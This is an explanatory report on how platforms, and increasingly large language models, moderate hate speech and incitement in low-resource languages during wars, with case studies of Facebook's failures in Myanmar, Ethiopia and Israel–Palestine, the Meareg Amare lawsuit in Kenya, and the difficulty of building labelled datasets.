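# Language-model content moderation in low-resource languages during armed conflict

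## What moderation in wartime requires and where the language gap lies

Content moderation means checking social media posts against a platform's rules and removing or restricting those that break them. Companies use both software and paid human reviewers. Much of the work concerns spam, nudity and scams. During an armed conflict, the same staff and software must also handle posts that call an ethnic group vermin, name a neighbour as a traitor or tell readers where to gather with weapons, and a mistake can lead to deaths.

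Platforms have moderated badly in several wars, most notoriously in Myanmar and Ethiopia, where hateful posts in Burmese, Amharic and Tigrinya stayed online while people were dying. Language was a large part of the problem, because the moderation software worked best in English and companies employed few people who could read the languages spoken where the fighting was. Since 2025 platforms have begun to hand the work to large language models (LLMs), general text models that can be instructed in ordinary words and are said to cover far more languages than the older software. How much that helps depends on how a post is handled at each step from publication to final decision.

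### One post in Tigrinya

Suppose someone in northern Ethiopia writes a post in Tigrinya, a language with about 10 million speakers, most of them in Eritrea and Ethiopia's Tigray region. The post calls members of another ethnic group locusts and says the town must be clean of them by Sunday. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described its moderation procedure in enough detail to follow the post through it.

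Before a post can be moderated, a user has to report it or software has to detect it. In January 2025, according to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), the company focused its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, it now waits for a user's report before it acts. In countries at war it may scan for hate speech by default, as it did in Libya in 2025. So software may detect the Tigrinya post, or the post may stay up until somebody reports it, depending partly on whether Meta is treating the country as a crisis. User reports are a weak safeguard because the first people to see a hateful post are often followers who agree with it.

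Platforms also receive reports of dangerous posts from trusted partners, which are local organisations with a direct reporting channel. Meta removed more than 60,000 items in 2025 as a result of its trusted partner programme, and partners' warnings about eastern Congo led the company to designate a crisis there.

Moderation software then has to identify the language of the post. Tigrinya shares the Ge'ez script with Amharic and Tigre, so the script alone is not enough to identify it. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (Gaim and Park, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, lists a dataset of 15,000 samples for training and testing software on this task. Misidentifying the language can send posts to moderators who don't understand them. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists in harmful-content detection and language technology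 for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One industry practitioner described a company that tried to match posts to the right moderators, but its language identification was so poor that it gave Kenyan moderators posts to label in Swahili dialects they did not understand. An LLM can process a post without this step, but the company still needs to know the language to choose a suitable reviewer or count errors by language.

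The next step is to decide whether the post breaks a rule. The older tool for this is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort posts into categories such as hateful and not hateful. According to *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), companies used to train a separate classifier for every language and every type of harm. Later, many of them fine-tuned one general model, training it further on labelled examples of this one task. Both approaches need people to supply labelled examples. With an LLM, a moderator can write the rule as an instruction and ask whether the post breaks it, giving no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). This is most of the appeal of LLMs for languages with hardly any labelled examples.

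Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people), send it to human reviewers or leave it up. Meta chooses how sure the model must be before a post is deleted, and since January 2025 it has generally required much more certainty than before. Software is also good at catching near copies of posts that the company has already judged, which helps when a rumour spreads through a region in identical words.

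A post referred to a human reviewer joins a queue. According to Meta's 2020 *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, the company prioritized posts for human review by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely they were to violate its rules. A reviewer who reads Tigrinya then decides, if the company has one on shift. The post's author can appeal. A few disputes go on to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta.

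### What the rules forbid

Hate speech is, broadly, an attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or religion, though platforms define it somewhat differently. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy covers direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on grounds that include race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, sex and disability. The policy puts comparisons to insects in its most serious tier and gives locusts as an example. The first half of the Tigrinya post is therefore an easy case, but only for a system that knows the Tigrinya word and recognises the group's name or nickname.

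Incitement is a narrower category, covering speech that urges others to violence, discrimination or hostility against a group and is likely to bring it about. This definition follows the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred amounting to incitement. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, points out that an early Facebook rule against "singling out" people by identity had a much lower threshold than the treaty. The threshold in today's rule is still well below the treaty's, since a plain insult can break the rule without urging anyone to act.

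A post can also incite without hateful words. "The town must be clean of them by Sunday" contains no slur, and whether it is a threat depends on who wrote it, what happened in the town last week and whether armed men follow the account. For attacks on a group's beliefs or institutions, Meta lists signs of likely harm that it looks for, including an ongoing conflict, recent violence against the group and a speaker in a position of authority. Few of these signs appear in the text of a post, which is a problem for any system that receives only the text.

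War also makes the exceptions harder to apply. The most serious tier does not protect groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes", and people may repeat hateful speech to condemn it or report on it if their intention is clear. A villager's account of a massacre may curse the soldiers responsible, mention their ethnicity and quote what they shouted. Someone who knows the events will recognize this as testimony, but a system that matches words will detect slurs, and if it deletes the post, the company will have suppressed a witness's account.

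### Counting the mistakes

Leaving up posts that break the rules is under-enforcement, and removing posts that do not is over-enforcement. Researchers put numbers on both by running a system over posts that people have already labelled. Here is an invented example with 1,000 Tigrinya posts, of which 50 break the rule:

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
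| System does not flag it | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule (30 out of 60, or 50%). Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags (30 out of 50, or 60%). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a system cannot get a high F1 score by flagging every post.

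These measures are used because accuracy, the share of posts judged correctly, can mislead. The system in the table has an accuracy of 95%, since it judges 950 of the 1,000 posts correctly. A system that never flagged anything would also score 95%, because prevalence, the share of all posts that break the rule, is only 5%. Many studies report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the categories. In the example, the harmless category's F1 of 0.97 raises macro F1 to 0.76, which seems respectable even though the system missed 20 of the 50 posts that break the rule.

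F1 also weights both kinds of mistake equally, so missing a call to murder counts the same as wrongly flagging a joke. A company that requires more certainty before it deletes a post, as Meta now does, will usually gain precision and lose recall. Whether that trade is sensible depends on how much harm the missed posts cause.

### Few texts, many speakers

A low-resource language has little digitised text and few labelled examples for building and testing language software, however many people speak it. Amharic, Oromo and Burmese are not small languages, and Tigrinya is not really one either. Amharic has about 78 million speakers, more than Italian, and half of them speak it as a second language. Oromo has about 45 million native speakers. Burmese has some 43 million speakers, 10 million of whom learned it as a second language.

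Far less text is available in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya than in English. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025), a study of how models transfer what they learn between languages, reports Wikipedia sizes of 10.7 gigabytes for English, 18 megabytes for Amharic, 3.71 for Oromo and 1.1 for Tigrinya. The English Wikipedia is nearly ten thousand times the size of the Tigrinya one. Wikipedia is only one source, and its style differs from that of Facebook posts, but it gives an idea of the scale of the gap. Labelled examples are scarcer still. Gaim and Park's table of the main public Tigrinya resources includes only one dataset for abusive language, which has 13,700 comments.

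Researchers do not agree on what makes a language "low-resource". Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found that a lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at about 40%. Other papers cited missing software tools, too few linguists or researchers, or a lack of money. These other shortages also matter for moderation, because more Tigrinya text would not by itself provide reviewers who speak Tigrinya.

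### Four parts of the gap

It helps to divide the gap between moderation in English and in Tigrinya into four parts: coverage, accuracy, knowledge of local context, and people. Improving one may not improve the others.

Coverage is whether any system exists for a language. Meta's *Detecting violations* page describes more than 15,000 reviewers working in over 80 languages, and the company's 2026 claim to reach the languages of 98% of people online is mainly a claim about coverage. Coverage can mean little. Meta's human rights report lists harder-to-moderate languages as a risk and pairs that risk with speech-recognition software for more than 1,600 languages. The software produces useful transcripts, but a reviewer or another system still has to judge them.

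Accuracy, measured by precision and recall, is how often an existing system is right. Nicholas and Bhatia give a reason to expect errors in low-resource languages. Multilingual models handle these languages by drawing connections to English, and they may carry over English assumptions.

A fluent outsider lacks knowledge of local context. In an example from the same paper, a model that has learned to link doves with peace may miss that Basque speakers often use *uso* ("dove") as a homophobic insult. In a war, this knowledge also goes out of date quickly as new nicknames and grievances appear.

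Finally, moderation requires people who can review decisions and answer for them. A specialist who had worked at a social media company told Shahid and colleagues that one firm had two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. Some practitioners in the same interviews valued AI models for sparing human reviewers a lot of tedious and distressing work. That seems right, but somebody still has to hear the villager's appeal, notice when the system has begun to misread a word, and explain what went wrong to the people it has harmed.

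### What closing the gap could mean

People who say that LLMs will close the language gap may mean one of three things: that LLMs will perform as well in Tigrinya as in English, that they will perform better than before, or that they will perform well enough for wartime, which is the most demanding standard.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company moves to AI-first enforcement only when the new technology has consistently outperformed its existing systems in testing. This rule is reasonable for English, but it sets a very low bar in a language where the existing system catches almost nothing.

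If recall on calls to violence in Tigrinya rises from 10% to 40%, it has quadrupled, and if recall in English is also 40%, the two languages are at parity. But 60 of every 100 calls to violence in Tigrinya still stay up, in a place where readers may act on them the same evening. A country at peace can tolerate that rate more easily, because the police are working and most threats are never carried out.

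"Good enough for a war" is hard to define, and no single score measures it. At a minimum, moderation seems to need high recall on the small number of most dangerous posts, decisions within hours, few deletions of witnesses' accounts, and someone able to reverse mistakes. A model that does worse in Tigrinya than in English might still be adequate if trusted partners and Tigrinya-speaking reviewers catch what it misses. Without them, even a model that scores as well in Tigrinya as in English might not be adequate.

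## Documented failures in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Israel and Palestine

Facebook's moderation failed in at least three conflicts. In Myanmar, the company employed hardly anyone who could read Burmese. In Ethiopia, it left reports of dangerous posts unanswered, in some cases for months. In Israel and Palestine, its software removed many legitimate Arabic posts and barely checked Hebrew ones. Facebook was using older classifiers, machine translation and human reviewers at the time, so these cases are not direct evidence about LLMs, but they give a fair idea of the problems an LLM would have to fix.

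Nearly all the evidence concerns Facebook, though other platforms may have done no better. Facebook was very widely used in these countries, and outsiders know more about it because the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents and its parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, published reviews it had commissioned.

### Myanmar, up to 2017

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west, and more than 700,000 people fled. Hateful posts about the Rohingya had been circulating for years on Facebook, which for most people in Myanmar was more or less the whole internet.

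In early 2015, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese, according to a Reuters investigation published in August 2018. By mid-2018, a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar, roughly one for every 300,000 of Facebook's approximately 18 million users there. Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya and other Muslims, some of them years old. Facebook also had few reviewers for Sri Lanka. According to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a commentary from a network of digital-rights groups, the company had two people to review Sinhala posts when anti-Muslim riots broke out there in 2018.

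The font people used also caused problems for the software. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, which does not follow the Unicode standard. Unicode gives each character its own number so that any program can tell which letters a text contains. Zawgyi used many of the numbers reserved for Burmese, and for minority languages such as Shan and Mon, to represent other shapes. The same word can therefore look identical in Zawgyi and Unicode but be stored as different strings of numbers. A list of banned words compiled in Unicode will miss the Zawgyi spellings, and Zawgyi text is close to gibberish to a classifier trained on Unicode. Facebook eventually built software to detect and convert Zawgyi, and Myanmar began an official switch to Unicode in 2019.

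Machine translation also failed. In one example from Reuters, a post urged people to kill every *kalar* (a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian origin) they saw in Myanmar. Facebook's tool translated it into an English sentence about not having a rainbow. An English-speaking reviewer who relied on the tool would have had no reason to remove the post.

User reports could have made up for some of this, but Facebook handled them badly too. In its detailed 2018 findings, the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar described reporting a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission. Commenters were calling for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the company's rules. Facebook took it down several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact there. Months afterwards,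 the mission still found at least 16 copies online.

In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger in Myanmar warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and warned Muslims that Buddhists were about to attack. Mark Zuckerberg later credited the company's systems with detecting the messages. Six Myanmar organisations responded in an open letter, saying that they had found the messages themselves and had emailed Facebook staff after the messages had already been spreading for days.

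#### What the official reviews concluded

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" there. The phrase is often quoted as a UN finding about Facebook, but the mission's written report that August was more careful. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate and the company's response as "slow and ineffective", and it called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world violence.

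Facebook commissioned an assessment of its role in Myanmar from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite offline violence, and Facebook agreed. The company reported that it had hired 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers, and that its software had found 63% of the hate speech removed in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 before any user reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017.

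The 63% figure is a share of the posts that Facebook removed, so it doesn't show what share of all hateful posts Facebook found. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing violent hate speech against the Rohingya in Burmese, and Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness withdrew them before they ran. The test was tiny and covered only advertisements, but the examples were blatant, and Facebook had promised to get better at detecting hate speech in Burmese.

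#### The argument about ranking

Beyond the complaint that Facebook failed to remove content, Amnesty International's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* alleges that the company's recommendation systems actively promoted anti-Rohingya material because it drew reactions. Facebook had for years presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). If Amnesty is right, that defence fails, and more reviewers would have only partly solved the problem.

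There seems to be good evidence that features such as recommendations and ranking for engagement helped hateful speech flourish on Facebook, as the company's own researchers wrote in leaked documents. This is harder to establish for Myanmar in 2017, because many of these documents concern other countries or later years. One of the closest is a 2020 internal analysis of a video by an anti-Muslim Burmese monk, which found that most of its views came from "Up Next" recommendations shown to people who had been watching something else. That is good evidence that recommendations spread hateful speech in Burmese, but it doesn't show how much they did so in the months before the massacres.

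The army also ran its own propaganda on the platform. In August 2018 Facebook took down 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the military, including the commander-in-chief's, which together had almost 12 million followers. Many such pages mixed propaganda with harmless entertainment and gossip, and a system that judges one post at a time is unlikely to identify who runs them.

### Ethiopia, 2020 to 2022

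From November 2020 until a truce in November 2022, Ethiopia's federal government fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray. Facebook had apologised for its failures in Myanmar before the war began, and could have been expected to know what to prepare.

Documents that Frances Haugen leaked suggest that Facebook was not ready for the war in Ethiopia. According to news organisations that read them, in 2020 the company had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, the country's two largest languages. In November 2021, a year into the war, Meta announced that it could detect hate speech automatically in both languages and had reviewers for Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. It did not list Tigrinya, the language of the region where the war was being fought, among the languages with automatic detection.

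Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023) reports that some multilingual models, the kind companies relied on for such languages, lacked entire characters of the Tigrinya alphabet. Such a model replaces any word it cannot represent with a marker for "unknown", so if that word is an insult, the model cannot use it to classify the post.

Meta said it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and had found about 98% of them before anyone reported them. As in Myanmar, these figures exclude hate speech the company missed. In June 2022, Global Witness and the legal non-profit Foxglove submitted 12 advertisements to Facebook in Amharic, one of the two languages with a classifier. The advertisements were based on real posts that called for the killing of Amhara, Oromo or Tigrayan people or dehumanised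 them. Facebook approved all 12.

In July 2021 a user wrote in Amharic that TPLF fighters had killed and raped people in the Raya Kobo area with the help of Tigrayan civilians. Meta's automated Amharic system flagged the post, a reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the post when the Oversight Board took up the case. In December 2021 the Board ruled that removing it had been right, because an unverified rumour of that kind could lead to imminent violence. Meta's staff had reached opposite conclusions about the same Amharic text, so a better grasp of the language would not have settled the matter.

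#### What trusted partners say happened

Trusted partners are supposed to catch what moderation misses. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian civil society (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Meta had partners in Ethiopia, but one said that Facebook staff answered its reports by saying they were not "arbiters of truth".

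The fullest account comes from a 2023 review by Internews, a media-support organisation that is itself one of Meta's trusted partners. The review drew on interviews with 24 partners in several countries. Some had waited months for a reply, including to reports about the war in Tigray, while partners working on Ukraine could expect an answer within about 72 hours. Meta objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture of the programme. That may be true, but only Meta holds the full record of reports and response times, and it did not publish it.

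If the comparison with Ukraine is right, language technology had little to do with the delay. Partners write to Meta in English and usually explain what a post means and why it is dangerous, but they lacked someone at the company with the time and authority to act.

Gathimba also alleges a commercial motive. She reads an internal document as showing that Facebook preferred "soft actions", measures milder than removal, because deleting inciting posts would have hurt Meaningful Social Interactions, the metric it used to measure and increase engagement. Gathimba is a critic writing a commentary, and Meta has described its investment in Ethiopian moderation quite differently. Still, any company that ranks posts by the reactions they get faces a trade-off between removing inciting posts and increasing engagement.

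### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the capital of Ethiopia's Amhara region. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified his ethnicity and alleged that he had links with the TPLF, and more posts followed. His son Abrham, interviewed in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026), said that the accusations were false and that the people who made them also published his father's university department and home address.

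Users called the professor a snake and a threat to the Amhara. Gathimba writes that some commenters urged others to act fast, complaining that the posts only served to warn him. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him outside his house. According to a lawsuit his son later brought, the professor lay dying in the street for seven hours while the men threatened anyone who tried to help.

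Abrham Meareg says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing (The Guardian, 2026, *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world*). Meta has not publicly explained what happened to those requests, so it's impossible to say exactly where moderation failed. The software may have missed the posts. A reviewer may have read them as political accusations, which the rules allow, or nobody may have opened the reports.

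Any system that judged each post separately would have had difficulty recognizing the danger. The word "snake" is easy to catch, but a photograph, a job title, an address and a claim that a man funds the enemy do not amount to hate speech unless the reader knows what was happening to Tigrayans in Bahir Dar that autumn. The comments were more explicit, and a reviewer who read the whole thread would have had a much better chance of seeing the danger.

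### The case in Kenya's High Court

Abrham Meareg filed a petition in Nairobi on 14 December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights organisation. Tekle, an Ethiopian who worked for Amnesty International, had also faced posts falsely calling him a TPLF agent, and says he can't safely go home. Fortune (2022) put the restitution they sought at about $2 billion. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), the money would go into two funds, one for victims of ordinary posts and one for victims of sponsored posts. The petition includes the Bureau's reporting on other Ethiopian families who blamed Facebook posts for the deaths of relatives.

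According to Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, the petitioners also want Meta to stop promoting viral hate, demote incitement, employ enough moderators in the relevant languages, and apologise for the professor's death. Foxglove supports the petitioners, so it is not a neutral source, but its list is useful because it gives ranking and staffing equal weight.

The petitioners sued in Kenya because a contractor called Sama reviewed Facebook posts from Ethiopia at a centre in Nairobi (Amnesty International, *Kenya*, 2024). Meta first argued that the case did not belong in a Kenyan court. According to a summary of the ruling by Global Freedom of Expression, a Columbia University project (*Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness*, 2025), the company said that Kenya's constitution does not apply to events in Ethiopia and that two of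 the petitioners were not Kenyan. It also said that it had no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, that its moderation contract there had ended in March 2023, and that Facebook's terms of service, which all users accept, send disputes to a US court.

On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected Meta's application to strike out the petition. He held that the court could hear claims about alleged rights violations arising from moderation in Kenya, and that the disputed facts about Meta's links to the country should be decided at trial. He also found that the petition raised questions serious enough for a bench of at least three judges, including whether a company can be liable when its automated systems amplify harmful posts and whether such systems discriminate between regions.

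The ruling did not decide anything about the killing. No court has yet found that Facebook amplified the posts, that the company was negligent, or that the gunmen acted because of what they had read, so these remain allegations. Meta says publicly that it has invested heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local knowledge.

Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately after the ruling, according to Amnesty International USA, and took its objection to the Court of Appeal. Foxglove reported a hearing in Nairobi in about July 2026 and expected the result within months. In late August, The Guardian reported that no court had yet heard the case itself, nearly four years after the filing.

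On 12 November 2026, the High Court was due to hear Meta's arguments against letting the petitioners add new evidence, a narrower matter than the publicity suggested. Gathimba, writing the day before, pointed out that the truce that ended the war in Tigray had since collapsed. By early December, neither side nor the press appeared to have reported an outcome of the hearing.

Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* sets out the history of two related lawsuits in Nairobi concerning the moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama, sued in May 2022 over irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, and lost that argument on appeal in September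 2024. Rulings expected in February 2026 were postponed, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). These employment disputes bear on what happened in Ethiopia because, if the allegations are right, the people deciding whether a post in Amharic or Tigrinya was a threat worked in conditions that would impair anyone's judgment.

### Israel and Palestine, 2021 and from 2023

In May 2021, police raids on the Al-Aqsa Mosque and protests over the planned eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to 11 days of war in Gaza. Facebook and Instagram deleted posts by Palestinians and restricted their accounts. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned a review, again from BSR, which was published in September 2022.

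BSR found that Meta had over-enforced its rules on Arabic posts, measured per user, and under-enforced them on Hebrew posts. This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so a Hebrew post calling for attacks on Arabs generally stayed up until someone reported it.

Arabic speakers benefited little from having a classifier. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) records a June 2025 panel at which Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights organisation Access Now said that removals of terrorist content in Arabic had been wrong 77% of the time. The figure comes from the leaked Facebook documents. If it is a share of removals, precision was 23%, and more than three legitimate posts were deleted for each one that broke the rules.

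People made mistakes as well. BSR found that Meta might not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. A contractor's employee also added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms after copying from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, so users who searched for the hashtag during the unrest at the mosque found nothing. BSR found bias that affected Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to document what was happening to them, but no intent to discriminate.

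In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because Facebook's translation tool had rendered his Arabic caption as a call to attack. According to *Haaretz*, he had written "good morning" under a picture of himself beside a bulldozer. The Digital Watch summary wrongly attributes this error and others from the region to an LLM. Older systems made them, so these cases do not show how often LLMs make such errors.

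#### What Meta changed, and what happened in October 2023

Meta committed to carrying out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and said it would study six more. It built a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and began working on sending Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza, posts breaking Meta's rules surged, and Meta responded by letting its software act on content with less confidence. Fatafta said the company cut the required confidence for Arabic content from 85% to 25%. *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported the change that October, gave the normal level as 80% and said the 25% setting was for hiding comments from the Palestinian territories. The *Journal* also reported that Meta was not yet using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

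If the model's estimates are accurate, a quarter of the comments it rates 25% likely to break a rule actually do. With the threshold lowered to 25%, the system hides all of these comments, though three out of four are harmless. At an 85% threshold, about one in seven of the comments that only just qualify is harmless. Lowering the threshold does catch more comments that break the rules, and Meta's defence that it had to act fast against a flood of violent material is partly reasonable. But wrongly hiding comments mostly harmed people who were living through the war and trying to describe it.

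The Oversight Board confirmed in December 2023, based on information from Meta, that the company had lowered its thresholds for several policies, including hate speech and incitement, after 7 October. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. One of the Board's cases was an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike near Gaza's al-Shifa hospital. Software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal without human review. Meta restored the video after the Board selected the case.

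Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 complaints of removed or suppressed posts from October and November 2023 and judged that 1,049 of them involved peaceful support for Palestine. The complaints document many mistakes, but because the organisation had asked people to send in examples, they are weak evidence of how common wrongful removal was or how Hebrew posts were treated in comparison.

Some of the over-enforcement came from the rules themselves. Meta used to remove the Arabic word *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", whenever a user applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, so even a perfectly accurate model would have deleted those posts. The word also covers people who die in accidents or as civilians in war. In March 2024, the Oversight Board found that *shaheed* accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase and recommended ending the blanket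 ban. Meta relaxed the rule that July.

### Does online hate cause offline violence?

It seems likely that years of dehumanising posts made the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya easier to carry out and more popular at home. Campaigners and companies both have reasons to overstate their case. APC writes that extreme online hate "triggered" the flight of the Rohingya, but soldiers drove them out under a plan and a chain of command, and it is far from clear that the army needed Facebook for it. The UN mission asked for an independent study of the posts' role, but nobody seems to have produced one that could separate their effect from that of old prejudice, state propaganda and the army's own decisions.

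There is better evidence from other places on whether media increases violence. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when hostility to refugees surged on social media in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily. This difference largely disappeared during local internet and Facebook outages. Because the outages had nothing to do with local politics, they help separate Facebook's effect from that of local politics. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2019) found that the Russian network VK increased ethnic hate crime in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong, but had little effect elsewhere. The closest parallel for mass killing is *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), which compared Rwandan villages with good and poor reception of a radio station that called for the extermination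 of the Tutsi. It attributed about a tenth of participation in the genocide to the station's broadcasts.

By contrast, Asimovic and colleagues (2021) found that people in Bosnia who were paid to leave Facebook for the week around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide had slightly worse opinions of other ethnic groups afterward than those who stayed. They may have had less contact with those groups. The experiment measured only attitudes, and the country was at peace.

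Together, these studies make it likely that online hate adds to violence where hostility already exists, as it did in both Myanmar and Ethiopia. None of them measures the effect of moderation. Outages remove everything at once, but a platform that deletes 40% of the calls to violence might prevent much less than 40% of the harm, since people will see the remaining posts and hear the same things elsewhere. Rest of World similarly concludes that it is hard to say how much difference better moderation would have made in Tigray.

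The claim that posts led to Meareg Amare's killing is easier to test than a claim about a whole population, because the suspected mechanism is simple. Someone reads a post that names a man and gives his address, then goes there. One test would be to find out whether his killers had seen the posts. Deleting one such post early might therefore do real good. No one has shown that it would have saved Meareg, who was a known Tigrayan in a hostile city, and his killers may have had other ways to find him.

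### Which failures were about language

The table sorts the main failures by cause. Several belong in more than one row, and the entries on ranking and on motives in Ethiopia are allegations.

| Cause | Myanmar | Ethiopia | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | Zawgyi text, useless translations | No Amharic or Oromo classifier in 2020 | No Hebrew classifier in 2021, an imprecise Arabic one |
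| Staffing | Two Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015 | Too few reviewers for some languages | Arabic posts sent to reviewers who may not have known the dialect |
| Reporting and appeals | Four rejected reports of one post | Months of silence for some trusted partners | Appeals rejected by software alone |
| Ranking | Recommendation of hateful posts and videos | Amplification of posts about Meareg Amare | Less prominent in the evidence |
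| Priorities and rules | Growth with hardly any local staff | "Soft actions" preferred to removal | Lowered thresholds, the ban on *shaheed* |

LLMs are most relevant to the first row, since a company can use one in a new language with few or no labelled examples. In 2021, Meta's software searched for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and this ability alone could have closed that gap. How accurate an LLM's judgments would be is a separate, major question.

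A language model can help with staffing to a degree. If it could do a tolerable first screening of every report, a handful of Burmese speakers could spend their time on the worst posts. That would not have been enough on its own in Raya Kobo, where the staff could read the post but disagreed about what it would lead to.

Better models are less likely to solve the problem of where companies set removal thresholds. They remove fewer legitimate posts for each dangerous one they catch, at any threshold. But Meta will still decide how many wrongful deletions in Gaza are acceptable, and the pressure to lower the threshold in an emergency will be just as strong. A cheap model that seems to understand every language may even make it easier to drop human review of appeals.

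LLMs mostly can't be used to rank posts, but a company could use an LLM's verdict to stop recommending a post while a person checks it. This would have been valuable in all three conflicts. Facebook could have done something similar with its older classifiers by slowing the spread of doubtful posts. If Gathimba is right about the engagement metric, it didn't because of what it stood to lose.

The professor's case is hard to classify because his son had already told Facebook which posts were putting his father in danger. An LLM could have read those reports within seconds and put them at the top of the queue, which might have been enough if the problem was that nobody opened them. If someone did read them and decided that an address and an accusation broke no rule, the model would have needed either a better rule or knowledge of what was happening in Bahir Dar that October.

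## How a language model moderates a post in a language it has seen little of

Facebook lacked an Amharic or Oromo classifier in 2020 largely because building one took thousands of labelled posts in each language. An LLM can moderate posts without any labelled examples, but how well it understands them depends on how much text its developers had in that language or in related ones.

### The older method

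Developers began by collecting posts, but hate speech is rare, so a random sample contains very little of it. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, wanted to collect abuse aimed at women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. An existing sample of 45,000 Kenyan posts held only 17 examples, so they asked the public to send examples through messaging apps and searched X for keywords that local organisations had drawn up. This produced about 19,000 items, though a keyword search only finds abuse that uses the listed words. To save labour they used active learning, in which a model picks the posts it classifies with the least confidence, people label those, and the model is trained again. They ended up with 3,022 labelled posts across the three languages.

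Two native speakers labelled the posts in each language, and a more experienced colleague settled their disagreements. After two rounds, the team realised that the guidelines were unclear about female slurs aimed at men, so they rewrote them and relabelled the earlier posts. Even then, the labellers often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a post was about gender ranged from 0.40 in Arabic to 0.66 in French, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Threats and calls to violence are the category that matters most in a war, but the finished Swahili set contained just 12 of them.

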